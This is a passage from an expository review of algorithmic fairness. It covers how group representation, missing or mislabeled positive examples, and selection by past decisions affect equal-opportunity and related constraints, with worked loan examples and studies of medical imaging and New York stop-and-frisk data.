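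This result is weaker than its name suggests. A bound of 1/4 does not rule out perfect parity, because equal error rates above c give R = 1. For example, a model that guesses at random everywhere satisfies the bound. The theorem does not guarantee a disparity for every method, but the construction does produce one for any method that learns the easy group. With c = 0.05 and no errors inside the group, R is at least 5.

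The bound also doesn't depend on either group's size. Than attributes the disparity to small groups being hard to learn from a limited sample, but the hard cells could hold 95% of the population and the proof would be the same. They are hard because no cell's label gives any information about another's. But real applicants with similar histories tend to have similar outcomes, which is why learning from records works. The task also changes with the sample size n, since it needs at least 2n cells. If the number of cells were fixed, more data would eventually reveal every label.

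Than also concludes that strict fairness can require exponentially many records. To argue this, Than lets c shrink slowly as n grows and shows that the worst-case error cannot fall faster than c. But c is part of the standard used to evaluate the learner and has no effect on the learner itself. Setting c = 1 in the same inequality shows that the worst-case error is at least (1 − p)/4 at every sample size, with or without a fairness requirement. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee for every conceivable task, but it does not estimate the disparity in a particular lending or medical dataset. Than leaves the severity in real applications as an empirical question.

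Another theorem in the same paper covers gaps that persist with unlimited data. If no model of the chosen kind can get a group's error below some level, then any such model with equal error rates across groups has an overall error at least that high. This happens, for instance, when B's repayers lie in the middle of its range, because a single threshold cannot pick them out. The bound does not cover the shared-threshold example, because a threshold of −1 classifies B perfectly. The problem in that example is that no single threshold suits both groups.

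### Removing a group from real training data

Ceccon and colleagues tested how much a group's share of the training data matters in some widely used datasets by randomly removing none, 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's training records. They repeated each training run ten times. They used logistic regression, random forests and support vector classifiers for five tabular datasets, and neural networks for two image datasets. No model received group membership as a feature.

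The table gives the advantaged group's true positive rate minus the disadvantaged group's. This difference is zero under equal opportunity. The tabular results are for logistic regression.

| Dataset and positive outcome | Group removed | None removed | 20% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, income above $50,000 | Women | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Adult, income above $50,000 | Unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
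| Compas, no new offence | Black defendants | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Crime, low violent crime | Communities not classed as white | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Folktables, employed | Non-white people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| German, good credit risk | People aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| NIH, disease on chest X-ray | Women | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Fitzpatrick 17k, skin tumour | People with dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

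Removing 80% of a group changed the gap in true positive rates by at most three points. Even removing the whole group significantly widened the gap only for women in the Adult and NIH data. In Adult, women's true positive rate fell from 0.53 to 0.41 with logistic regression, while men's hardly changed. With random forests, women's rate fell from 0.54 to 0.34, and the gap tripled from 0.10 to 0.30.

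A group sometimes did better when it was absent from the training data. With random forests, the true positive rate of unmarried people rose from 0.35 to 0.51, which halved the gap. Only 7% of unmarried people in the data earn more than $50,000, compared with 45% of married people, so a model trained on married people alone probably predicts high incomes more readily for everyone. Removing a group doesn't change any group's own base rate, but it does change the base rate of the pooled data, which can offset the loss of information about the missing group.

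Ceccon and colleagues warn against using these results as an excuse to neglect inclusion and suggest reserving scarce records of disadvantaged groups for testing.

The experiments provide little evidence about very small samples. The NIH data contributed one image for each of 30,805 patients, so about 2,300 women remained in training after an 80% cut, which is more than enough by the rules of thumb for minimum coverage. The German data are small, with 1,000 applicants, but the test set includes only about 11 young people who are good risks, so one changed prediction moves their true positive rate by nine percentage points.

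A flat row in the table also has two possible explanations. Either the features predict outcomes alike in both groups, so A's records can replace B's, or the shared rule followed the majority from the start. In the threshold example, the gap in true positive rates is 0.5 whether B makes up 20% of the records or none. Ceccon and colleagues only reduced a group's share, and a group that was already a minority had little influence on the rule to begin with. The small, steady gap in Folktables fits the first explanation. The large gap in Crime could reflect the second, although the groups' very different base rates (73% and 18%) could also produce it.

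### Skin, chest and face images

Changing a group's share of the training data has had clearer effects on the classification of some medical images. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, built training sets of skin photographs with seven mixes of men and women, from all male to all female. Each set had equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions, so the base rate was 1/2 for both sexes, and the test set was balanced. When men made up 75% or more of the training set, the models classified men's lesions better. When women made up 50%, 75% or 95%, the standard model did equally well on both sexes.

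A 5% share was therefore enough for men but not for women. Each set held roughly 3,500 training images, so 5% means fewer than 200. Raumanns and colleagues trained five models per mix and ran no significance tests, so the smaller differences are somewhat uncertain. In a parallel experiment on age, performance was best for the youngest patients and declined with age, even when older patients dominated the training set. If older patients' lesions are harder to classify, adding more of their records may do little to narrow this gap.

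Other comparisons are weaker evidence than they first appear. *Predictive Representativity* (Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues, 2025) trained skin-cancer classifiers on HAM10000, where about 5% of images show darker skin, and tested them on 165 images from Bogotá. One model had a positive predictive value of 0.897 for lighter skin and 0.484 for darker skin. Its true positive rates, 0.886 and 0.789, did not differ significantly.

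Base rates explain much of the gap in predictive value. Taken as simple counts, the published rates imply that 19 of the 58 lesions on darker skin were malignant, compared with at least 79 of the 107 on lighter skin. If the model had kept its error rates for lighter skin at the lower base rate, its predictive value would have been at most 0.60. The lower base rate therefore accounts for about 70% or more of the gap, before any effect of scarce training images. Some of the rest may come from moving the model from its original patients, in Austria and Australia, to a clinic in Colombia.

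*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a chest X-ray model did worst on patients under 40 in three datasets. These patients made up 19%, 32% and 6% of the data, and their F1 scores were 0.44, 0.62 and 0.34. The scores were higher where the group's share was larger, but this may not be due to share alone. F1 combines the true positive rate with the positive predictive value, so it also drops when disease is rarer.

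Evidence is mixed on whether balancing the training data evens out face recognition accuracy across demographic groups. According to *SynthFaces* (2026), a model trained on demographically balanced synthetic faces had an average error ratio between racial groups of 1.10, where 1 is parity, compared with 1.53 for a model trained on another synthetic collection, though the two collections may differ in more than balance. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025) cites earlier work in which equal numbers of people or images per group did not even out accuracy, and investigates the brightness of faces as a cause instead.

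### Why share matters for some groups and not others

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested an explanation for these conflicting results. They took models trained on a random part of a dataset and retrained the last layer on samples of fixed size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They repeated this for many groupings of chest X-rays, skin images and online comments, including groupings by camera or image source.

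A group's share of the retraining sample affected performance for some groups but not others. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether the sample contained only older patients or none, but accuracy on one source of skin images was almost 10% lower when the sample had none from that source. Three common explanations did not consistently predict which groups would benefit from a larger share: whether the group was rare in the original training data, had poor accuracy to begin with, or had few positives or negatives.

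A better predictor was how differently the model represents the two groups internally. Before its final decision, a neural network converts each image or text into a list of numbers. Alloula and colleagues compared the distributions of these lists between groups, separately for positives and negatives, using total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for those that do not overlap.

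They prove that if the internal representation stays fixed and this distance is at most ε for both outcomes, changing the groups' shares cannot alter a group's accuracy by more than 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. For example, if ε is 0.03 and overall accuracy does not change, changing the shares cannot move either group's accuracy by more than 6 percentage points.

The same distance limits violations of equalized odds. Approval is an event, so if a rule uses these representations, its approval rates for actual positives in A and B differ by at most ε. The same holds for actual negatives. In the threshold example, repayers lie between 0 and 2 in A and between −1 and 1 in B. Half of each range overlaps the other, so the distance is 0.5, which equals the gap in true positive rates at a threshold of 0.

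Groups separated by a large distance can still share one rule. People in B may often have feature values that are rare in A, even though any given value predicts the same outcome in both groups. A flexible model can then use one rule for everyone, but it has too few records in the range where B is common. This shortage causes estimation error, which more records of B will reduce.

Alloula and colleagues found that the distance correlated with sensitivity to group share in all their real datasets. Training whole networks from scratch produced the same pattern, with effects up to ten times as large, which suggests that retraining only the last layer understates how much share can matter. Training a model to represent groups more alike cut the distance by about 13% and reduced the already slight effect of share from 0.01 to zero. This is only preliminary evidence that the distance causes the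 sensitivity.

### Large pretrained models

Developers now often start from a large model that someone else has trained on broad data. Alloula and colleagues adapted two such models for radiology, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each trained on more than a million images. Representations differed most between groups defined by imaging procedure or angle of view, followed by age, ethnicity and gender. As expected from these differences, balancing the new training data by procedure or view raised average group accuracy by two to three points, whereas balancing by gender or race had little effect.

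A balanced mix of groups is not always best, even when the total number of examples is the same. In *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets*, Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues (2026) adapted pretrained models using only patients under 60, only patients 60 or over, or both. They matched the numbers of positives and negatives across the three training sets and tested on patients of all ages. Their main measure was average precision, which summarizes how well a model ranks positives above negatives, where 1 is a perfect score.

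EVA-X, a chest X-ray model, was trained to detect enlarged hearts. With 100 positive examples, it scored 0.54 when trained on a mix of younger and older patients, 0.60 when trained only on younger patients and 0.64 when trained only on older ones. With 500 positives, training on either age group alone was not significantly better than training on the mix. A retinal model for eye disease did significantly better with mixed training than with older patients alone at 300 positives, but not at 100 or 400.

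As the number of positives grew, EVA-X gained more from younger patients than from older ones, while DINOv3, a general-purpose image model, showed the opposite shift on the same X-rays. The best mix therefore depended on the model, the amount of data and the patients. Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues' confidence intervals account for chance in the selection of test patients but not in training, so some of these reversals could be due to variation between training runs.

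## What goes wrong when a group's positive examples are missing

When a group has too few records, collecting more of the same kind reduces errors due to chance, but it does not correct for missing positives. In the loan example's missing-positives sample, half of B's would-be repayers are absent, and a sample a thousand times larger with the same fault would be just as misleading about B. Blum and Stangl isolate this problem by assuming unlimited data.

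### How a learner comes to refuse everyone in a group

In this model, a fraction r of the population belongs to group B and the rest to group A. Each group has its own Bayes-optimal classifier, and both classifiers approve the same fraction of their group. Because of noise, each person's true outcome differs from the classifier's prediction with probability η < 1/2. People whom their group's classifier approves therefore have a positive outcome with probability 1 − η, and everyone else with probability η, so the two groups have equal true base rates. The training sample contains everyone in A, all of B's negatives, and each of B's positives with probability β. The learner can use group membership and looks for the classifier with the fewest errors on this sample.

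Take η = β = 1/3, and suppose B has 1,800 applicants, half of whom should be approved.

| Applicants in B | Repayers in the population | Defaulters in the population | Repayers in the sample | Defaulters in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should be approved | 600 | 300 | 200 | 300 |
| Should be refused | 300 | 600 | 100 | 600 |

In the sample, defaulters outnumber repayers even among the people who should be approved. The Bayes-optimal classifier makes 400 errors on these 1,200 records, while refusing everyone makes 300. An unconstrained learner therefore refuses everyone in B, even though half of them would repay.

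Measuring accuracy on more data with the same fault would not reveal the mistake, because refusing everyone in B has an error rate of 25% on the sample, lower than the Bayes-optimal classifier's 33%. In the population, refusing everyone in B has an error rate of 50%, while the Bayes-optimal classifier's is still 33%.

The learner's rule for B changes abruptly. It stays correct as long as (1 − η)β > η, meaning that repayers still outnumber defaulters among those who should be approved. If the loan classifier from earlier is Bayes-optimal, with η = 0.2, this holds until β falls to 1/4. Losing half of B's positives would then leave the learner's decisions unchanged, but losing more than three quarters would make it refuse everyone in B.

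Real applicants do not fall into just two risk classes. Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give a formula that covers any mixture of risks. If a person in B has a true chance q of a positive outcome, similar people in the sample have a positive outcome at the rate

βq / (βq + 1 − q).

With β = 1/2, applicants from B with a 60% chance of repaying appear to have a 43% chance. A learner that approves anyone whose apparent chance is above 50% will approve only applicants from B whose true chance is above 1/(1 + β), or 67%. The true chance needed for approval rises gradually as more positives go missing. But the ranking of people within B stays the same, so lowering the 50% cutoff for B by the right amount would undo the damage.

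### Which criteria the right classifier still meets

As in the loan example, when positive examples go missing at random, the Bayes-optimal classifier's true and false positive rates stay the same, so the classifier still satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds on the faulty sample.

In the table above, however, the model's approval rate for B falls from 50% to 42% and its positive predictive value falls from 67% to 40%, so it appears to violate demographic parity and predictive parity. Calibration within groups does not help either, because a score calibrated to this sample assigns people who should be approved a 40% chance of repaying, which reproduces the distortion.

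If the right classifier violates a fairness constraint on the sample, the learner must choose a different classifier. Blum and Stangl illustrate this for demographic parity with β = 1/2 and no noise. If half of each group would repay and the features reveal exactly who, the right classifier approves half of A but only a third of B's remaining records. If A is the larger group, the learner satisfies demographic parity with the fewest errors on the sample by also approving a quarter of B's defaulters. In the population, it then approves 62.5% of B and 50% of A, so the constraint has created a disparity.

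### Recovery through an equal-opportunity constraint

Now suppose the learner may choose only among classifiers with equal true positive rates on the sample. It can still choose the right classifier. But refusing everyone in B now leads to more errors, because the true positive rate in B would be zero and the classifier would have to refuse every positive example in A as well.

Blum and Stangl prove that only three candidates can then have the fewest errors: the Bayes-optimal classifier, refusing everyone in both groups and approving everyone in both groups. The last never wins when only positives are missing. To compare the first two, consider the people who should be approved. In A, approving one of them instead of refusing avoids an error with probability 1 − η and causes one with probability η, for a net gain of 1 − 2η. In B, some of the positives are missing, so the net gain per original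 applicant is only (1 − η)β − η, which may be negative. Weighting by the groups' shares gives the condition for recovery:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0.

When this condition holds, the most accurate equal-opportunity classifier on the faulty sample is the Bayes-optimal classifier for the population. The learner does not need to know β.

With η = 0.4 and β = 0.1, nine in ten of B's positives are missing. The condition holds if B is a quarter of the population and fails if B is 40%:

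- r = 0.25: 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × (0.06 − 0.4) = 0.065
- r = 0.40: 0.60 × 0.2 + 0.40 × (0.06 − 0.4) = −0.016

In the second case, the learner does best on the sample by refusing everyone in both groups. The change happens when B's share reaches about 37%.

A smaller group B helps here because its distorted records carry less weight. In the shared-threshold example, being smaller hurt a group because the majority's pattern set the cutoff for everyone. Here each group has its own rule, and only the true positive rates must match. Group A's records are complete, so the larger A is, the more strongly they favour the correct true positive rate for both groups.

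If η is below 1/3 and B is less than half the population, the condition holds for every β above zero. When B is a quarter of the population, this is true for η as high as 3/7. Losses at successive stages don't change this, as long as they affect only B's positives. For example, if half of B's positives drop out at each of three hiring stages, β is 1/8.

### When risks vary by degrees

Exact recovery depends on the gap between the two risk classes. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) restates the result that the most accurate classifier under a constraint such as equal opportunity applies a separate cutoff to each group's outcome probabilities. In Blum and Stangl's model, nobody has a probability between η and 1 − η, so every cutoff in that gap produces the same decisions. For exact recovery, the constraint only needs to move both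 cutoffs into the gap.

Sharma and Deshpande use this to extend the result to noise that varies from person to person but never exceeds η. The same condition is then sufficient if the Bayes-optimal classifier satisfies equal opportunity. For uniform noise, they prove that the condition is necessary and sufficient, as Blum and Stangl had already noted.

Without a gap, the constraint corrects most of the error but not all of it. Suppose that the chances of repaying are spread smoothly and in the same way in both groups. Equal true positive rates then require a single cutoff t on the true chance of repaying. At the best t, approving slightly more people neither raises nor lowers the number of errors on the sample:

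(1 − r)(2t − 1) + r(βt − (1 − t)) = 0, so t = 1 / (2 − r(1 − β)).

With r = 0.2 and β = 1/2, this cutoff is 0.526. An unconstrained learner would use 0.5 for A and 0.667 for B. The constraint lowers B's cutoff considerably, but leaves a slightly strict cutoff for both groups. The recovery condition is equivalent to 1 − η > t. In the earlier example 1 − η is 0.6, so the condition holds when B is a quarter of the population (t = 0.563) but fails when B is 40% (t = 0.610).

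Sharma and Deshpande also try to cover arbitrary data by comparing the constrained classifier with one that may leave borderline cases undecided. They state that, under the same condition, the two classifiers agree on everyone the second one decides. But their proof assumes that nobody is borderline. If A has many borderline applicants and B has none, the most accurate way to equalize true positive rates may be to approve A's borderline applicants along with poor risks in B.

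Another of their theorems applies to any type of model whose best classifier is unaffected by small distortions of the data, but it requires the sample to keep positives and negatives at nearly equal rates. At the 5% tolerance in their illustration, a sample that keeps all of B's negatives must also keep at least 95% of B's positives. The theorem is therefore of little use when a sample loses a much larger share of one label than the other.

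### When positives are mislabeled

Positives can also stay in the data with the wrong label. Let ν be the probability that a remaining positive in B is labeled negative. Mislabeling does more damage than losing positives because each error removes a positive and adds a negative. With the loan classifier's noise of 0.2, an unconstrained learner refuses everyone in B once more than three eighths of B's positives are mislabeled, whereas more than three quarters would have to be missing for the same result.

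The correctly labeled positives are still a random selection, so the true positive rate does not change. The apparent false positive rate rises, as it did in the loan example. Equalized odds therefore rules out the right classifier. With no noise, for instance, that classifier has a false positive rate of zero in A but appears to approve some negatives in B. The learner can equalize the rates only by refusing some of B's real repayers or approving some of A's defaulters.

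Blum and Stangl write that demographic parity fares about the same when examples are mislabeled as when they are missing. This appears to be a mistake. Mislabeling removes nobody from the sample, so approval rates there match those in the population and the right classifier satisfies demographic parity. In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) likewise find that demographic parity can remain robust to some data biases, while models trained on biased data can seriously violate equalized odds. Sharma and Deshpande's conditions for recovery under demographic parity and equal opportunity are identical when no records are missing.

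The table summarizes when each constraint, measured on the faulty sample, can recover the Bayes-optimal classifier.

| Constraint | Positives missing | Positives mislabeled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes, under a condition | Yes, under a condition | Yes, under two conditions |
| Equalized odds | Yes, under the same condition as equal opportunity | No | No |
| Demographic parity | No | Yes, under the same condition as equal opportunity | Not in general |

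The two conditions for the combined case also allow for missing negatives:

- (1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋) > 0
- (1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)) > 0

The first ensures that the right classifier beats refusing everyone, and the second that it beats approving everyone.

Missing and mislabeled examples together can leave a group's recorded base rate looking normal. In an example from Blum and Stangl, a quarter of each group is positive and the true labels have no noise. Suppose group B has 300 positives and 900 negatives. If two thirds of the negatives are lost and half of the positives are labeled negative, B has 150 recorded positives among 600 records, which is still a quarter. Comparing base rates therefore reveals no problem, and reweighting the data to equalize them changes nothing. But because half of the people who should be approved carry the wrong label,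 approving them all produces as many training errors as refusing them all. With slightly more mislabeling, the learner refuses everyone in B. The equal-opportunity constraint still recovers the right classifier.

### Demographic parity with a full list of applicants

Sharma and Deshpande also give conditions under which demographic parity recovers the right classifier when positives are missing. This seems to contradict Blum and Stangl's counterexample, but Sharma and Deshpande measure approval rates differently. They assume that losing positives doesn't change these rates, which is true only if the rates are calculated from a complete set of people. A lender might have such a set if it kept every application but lost some repayment records.

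The distorted outcome probabilities still affect the learner in this case. Let s be the apparent chance of repaying among people in B who should be approved, given by the formula above with q = 1 − η. For missing positives, the main condition becomes

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r(2s − 1) > 0.

With η = 0.4 and β = 0.1, s is 0.13, and recovery is possible only if B makes up less than about 21% of the population, compared with a limit of 37% under equal opportunity.

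### Tests with limited data

Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues tested Blum and Stangl's result on artificial data in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022). They put 20% of people in group B, gave everyone three features and set η to 0.4. They deleted varying fractions of group B's positive examples from the training data and fitted a seven-parameter logistic regression under an equalized-odds constraint. They measured how often the model's decisions matched those of the Bayes-optimal classifier on unaltered test data, averaged over 50 runs and all levels of deletion.

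| Training records before deletion | Agreement with the Bayes-optimal classifier | Comparison with an unconstrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 83.7% | Often worse when few or moderately many positives were missing |
| 3,000 | 94.2% | Worse when 20% or fewer were missing |
| 30,000 | 98.2% | Better at almost every level of loss |

With 300 records and 90% of B's positives deleted, agreement for B was only about 64%. Such a sample starts with about 60 records of B, about 30 of them positive. The deletion leaves only about three positives, which is very little data for a constraint on the true positive rate.

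Akpinar and colleagues conclude that the theory may not apply where data are limited or few positives are missing. Their test was hard, however, because with η = 0.4 even the Bayes-optimal classifier is right only 60% of the time. Less noisy problems would probably need fewer records. Their paper also omits the "− η" term from the recovery condition, which makes the condition hold automatically, but their settings satisfy the correct version too.

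They next broke the model's assumptions one at a time, using 30,000 training records. When the Bayes-optimal classifier approved 80% of A and 50% of B, and 40% of B's positives were missing, agreement for B fell to 42%. These approval rates exaggerate the difference in outcomes because there is so much noise, and 56% of A and 50% of B are actually positive. But the Bayes-optimal classifier has a true positive rate of 0.86 in A and 0.60 in B, so it violates equalized odds in the population as well, and the constraint excludes it however good the data are.

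Deleting B's records regardless of outcome had less effect until very few remained. Agreement for B fell to 69% when 99% of its records were deleted, leaving about 60. Setting one feature to zero for some members of B usually left agreement above 95%, but setting it to zero for all of them lowered agreement to 64%. Giving B a different rate of label noise from A also lowered agreement. With noise of 0.4 in A and half of each group approved, the Bayes-optimal classifier has a true positive rate of 0.6 in A and 1 minus B's own noise in B. Because these rates differ, the classifier violates both equal opportunity and equalized odds, so neither constraint can recover it. Blum and Stangl's kind of mislabeling affects B's positives at random and leaves the true positive rate unchanged.

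### What the sample cannot show

Recovery depends on the true base rates being equal, and no one can confirm this from the sample alone. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) prove in *How to be fair?* that label-dependent loss of records can explain any difference in sample base rates, except in extreme cases where a group has no positives or no negatives. The loan sample with a base rate of 1/3 in B therefore fits both equal true rates and a real difference. To determine which is true, someone must know how the records came to be missing or find better data.

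Mislabeling, by contrast, cannot explain every difference. In an invented hiring dataset from Favier and colleagues, every man with a doctorate has a positive label and every man with only a bachelor's degree has a negative one. If the chance of a wrong label depends only on sex and true outcome, men's labels must all be correct, because any errors would have broken at least one of these patterns. So 45 of the 63 men, or 71%, are truly positive. Two thirds of women with doctorates have positive labels, so at most a third of truly positive women can be mislabeled as negative. Correcting those labels could raise the share of positive women from 27% to at most 41%, still far below the share for men.

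Selection also becomes testable under a stronger assumption, that people with the same features have the same true chance of a positive outcome in both groups. If records are missing only according to group and outcome, the ratio of B's odds of a positive to A's in the data must then be the same for every set of features. In another invented dataset, women's odds are two thirds of men's both among people with a master's degree and among those with a doctorate, which fits this explanation. If the ratios varied beyond chance, the explanation would fail. A constant ratio does not prove it, because women's true odds could be lower by that factor.

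Favier and colleagues' other main result is that a model can recover the true probabilities and still look unfair on the sample. Suppose half of B's 1,000 members have a 0.8 chance of a positive outcome, the other half have a 0.2 chance, and half of the positives are missing.

| True chance | Members in the population | Positives left | Negatives left | Records in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
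| 0.8 | 500 | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| 0.2 | 500 | 50 | 400 | 450 |

B's true chances average 0.50 in the population but (300 × 0.8 + 450 × 0.2) / 750 = 0.44 in the sample, because most of the missing records belong to people with high chances. If A has the same mix and no missing records, its average is 0.50. The correct model's average score in the sample is therefore six points lower for B than for A, although the two averages are equal in the population. A developer who closed this gap by adding 0.06 to every score in B would raise B's population average to 0.56. The gap disappears only if the features do not help predict outcomes in B.

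This explains the results of simulations that Wick and colleagues published in 2019. They trained some models with a penalty for differences between the groups' average predictions. When positives were mislabeled, the penalty moved models towards the fair result. When records were missing, calculating the penalty on the faulty sample made models overcorrect. Calculating it on a separate, unbiased set of people without outcome labels kept a model accurate and fair, because the averages in that set were correct.

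Favier and colleagues found a similar pattern in their simulations with adversarial debiasing, which trains a model so that a second model cannot determine people's group from its predictions. This method performed better than the others they tested when labels were wrong, but under selection bias its correction put one of the groups at a disadvantage.

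## What goes wrong when past decisions select the records

When earlier decisions select records based on people's features, the sample can give a correct estimate of each person's chance of repaying and still mislead a developer who uses it to equalize error rates.

Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 applicants who would repay a loan, 500 with a score of 0.9 and 500 with a score of 0.6. The scores correctly estimate the chance of repaying. An earlier lender approved applicants with either score in A but only those with 0.9 in B, and the training sample contains only the applicants it approved. The table gives true positive rates for three new rules.

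| New rule | A, sample | B, sample | A, population | B, population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cut-off of 0.8 for both | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cut-off of 0.8 for both, then refuse half of B's 0.9s at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The first rule satisfies equal opportunity in the sample but rejects half of B's repayers in the population. A developer could not detect this from the sample, where a cut-off of 0.5 for B would give the same figures. The second rule is fair to repayers in the population but seems to favour B in the sample. If the developer tries to correct this by moving to the third rule, B's true positive rate in the population drops to half of A's.

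### Which group the remaining gap harms

Kallus and Zhou call the disparity that remains after such an adjustment residual unfairness, and they give a formula for it. Let Δ_A(t) be A's true positive rate in the population minus its rate in the sample when the cut-off is t, and define Δ_B(t) in the same way. If a classifier with cut-offs t_A and t_B has equal true positive rates on the sample, those rates cancel, and the gap in the population is

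TPR_A − TPR_B = Δ_A(t_A) − Δ_B(t_B).

For the first rule in the table, Δ_A is 0 and Δ_B is −0.5, so the gap is 0.5 in A's favour.

Kallus and Zhou give two conditions under which the gap harms B. The stronger one requires that A's recorded repayers score no higher overall than all of A's repayers, that B's recorded repayers score no lower overall than all of B's, and that there is a real difference in at least one group. Then no equal-opportunity classifier derived from the sample disadvantages A, and at least one disadvantages B. The small case above fits this condition. Most lenders, however, prefer high scorers in every group, so recorded repayers score higher than all repayers in both groups. The weaker condition allows for this, requiring only that every value of Δ_A exceeds every value of Δ_B over some range of cut-offs. Any equal-opportunity classifier with both cut-offs in that range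 then disadvantages B.

This can happen even if the earlier lender held both groups to the same standard. Suppose it approved everyone who scored above 0.7, and 80% of A's repayers score 0.9, compared with 50% of B's, while the rest score below 0.7. The sample includes only approved applicants, so a new cut-off of 0.8 for everyone has a true positive rate of 1 in both groups on the sample. In the population, the rates are 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B.

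Kallus and Zhou simulated 100,000 loan applicants, half of them from a disadvantaged group with fewer bank accounts and more missed payments on average. Applicants with better prospects were more likely to be approved. Every classifier that satisfied equal opportunity on the approved applicants, with a true positive rate between 0.58 and 0.95, was biased against the disadvantaged group in the full population.

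Which group is harmed depends on how the records were selected. Kallus and Zhou took data on credit card holders and removed the tenth with the lowest incomes. The adjusted classifiers then disadvantaged people below the median age over a range of cut-offs. When they instead removed the tenth with the lowest income per dependant, the classifiers disadvantaged older people, who tend to earn more but also have larger households. If selection depends on group membership alone, as in the random-loss sample, rates that are equal in the sample are also equal in the population.

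### Stop-and-frisk in New York

Kallus and Zhou also studied New York's stop-and-frisk programme, in which police stopped, questioned and sometimes searched people on suspicion of a crime. Officers made about 600,000 stops in 2011, and around 90% produced no evidence of a crime. Officers filed a report on each stop, but no comparable record exists for the people they did not stop.

Kallus and Zhou trained a logistic regression on stops for suspected weapon possession to predict that a search would find no weapon. A positive is an innocent person, and a false negative is an innocent person whom the model targets. They adjusted the model to satisfy equal opportunity or equalized odds among the people stopped, weighting the targeting of an innocent person 25 times as heavily as a missed weapon. They then estimated its error rates for the city's population.

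| | Equal opportunity: innocent people targeted | Equalized odds: innocent people targeted | Equalized odds: people with weapons missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People stopped, every group | 11% | 14% | 20% |
| City: white | 11% | 15% | 22% |
| City: Black | 14% | 17% | 15% |
| City: Black Hispanic | 15% | 19% | 15% |
| City: white Hispanic | 20% | 22% | 12% |
| City: other | 16% | 17% | 18% |

After the equal-opportunity adjustment, the model would wrongly target 20% of innocent white Hispanic people but 11% of innocent white people. Equalized odds narrows this gap to seven points, but white people with weapons are then the most likely to go undetected.

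The city figures are estimates, because nobody searched a representative sample of New Yorkers. Kallus and Zhou used census data to weight each stop so that the mix of race and police precinct matched the city's. Within each racial group, the changes in the table therefore come entirely from changing how much weight each precinct gets.

This method assumes that, within a precinct and racial group, the other recorded features are as common among residents as among the people stopped. These features include 30 possible reasons for suspicion, such as "furtive movement". Residents whom the police did not stop probably showed fewer of these reasons, so the model would probably target fewer innocent people than the table suggests. The effect on the gaps between groups is unclear. The method also assumes that people with the same recorded features are equally likely to carry a weapon whether or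 not an officer stopped them.

### When decisions depend on things nobody recorded

Officers and lenders often notice things that never enter the records. Rambachan and Roth (2019) show in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that, when this happens, greater prejudice against a group in past decisions can make a model trained on the records favor that group more.

Suppose some applicants in B have identical records. Half of them impress the loan officer in an interview, and 90% of these would repay, compared with 50% of the others. If the officer approves all of them, 70% of their loans in the data are repaid. If a more prejudiced officer approves only the impressive ones, 90% are repaid. A model trained without the interview results gives every applicant with this record a score of 0.7 if it learns from the first officer's data and 0.9 if it learns from the second's. The more prejudiced officer's data therefore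 produces a model that is more favourable to B.

Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. They prove it for police searches, where prejudiced officers search more people in a group instead of approving fewer. Officers who search nearly every Black pedestrian do not pick out those who behave suspiciously, so a smaller fraction of their searches finds contraband. A model trained on these searches predicts a lower risk for Black pedestrians, and an automated rule based on it would search fewer of them.

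A favourable score can still be wrong. In the loan example, the true repayment rate is 70%, so a lender relying on the score of 0.9 would see three times as many defaults in B as it expected. Bias reversal also depends on what the model learns to predict. A model trained to imitate the officers' decisions inherits their prejudice. A model can also inherit it if the developer counts everyone the police did not search as carrying nothing, because contraband then appears in the data more often for the group that officers search more. Developers of bail models must similarly choose how to treat detained defendants, because nobody knows whether they would have returned to court. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, compared five ways of treating them in Pennsylvania's court records.

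These results are compatible with Kallus and Zhou's. Rambachan and Roth ask how a model's predictions change as the earlier decision-maker becomes more prejudiced, assuming the developer makes no fairness adjustment. Kallus and Zhou ask whether such an adjustment still works outside the sample. A model could overrate B's applicants and still refuse too many of them if equalizing error rates on the sample led the developer to set B's cut-off too high.

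### What a correction needs

Kallus and Zhou show how to estimate error rates in the population from selected records. Each record gets a weight of 1 divided by the probability that a person with those features, in that group, entered the sample. For each group,

TPR in the population = (total weight of repayers whom the new rule approves) / (total weight of all repayers).

Suppose the earlier lender had approved a random fifth of B's applicants who scored 0.6, instead of none. The sample would then contain 500 repayers who scored 0.9 and about 100 who scored 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.8, the unweighted true positive rate is 500/600, or 0.83. Weighting those who scored 0.9 by 1 and those who scored 0.6 by 5 gives the correct rate, 500/(500 + 500) = 0.5. The developer can then choose cut-offs that equalize the corrected rates.

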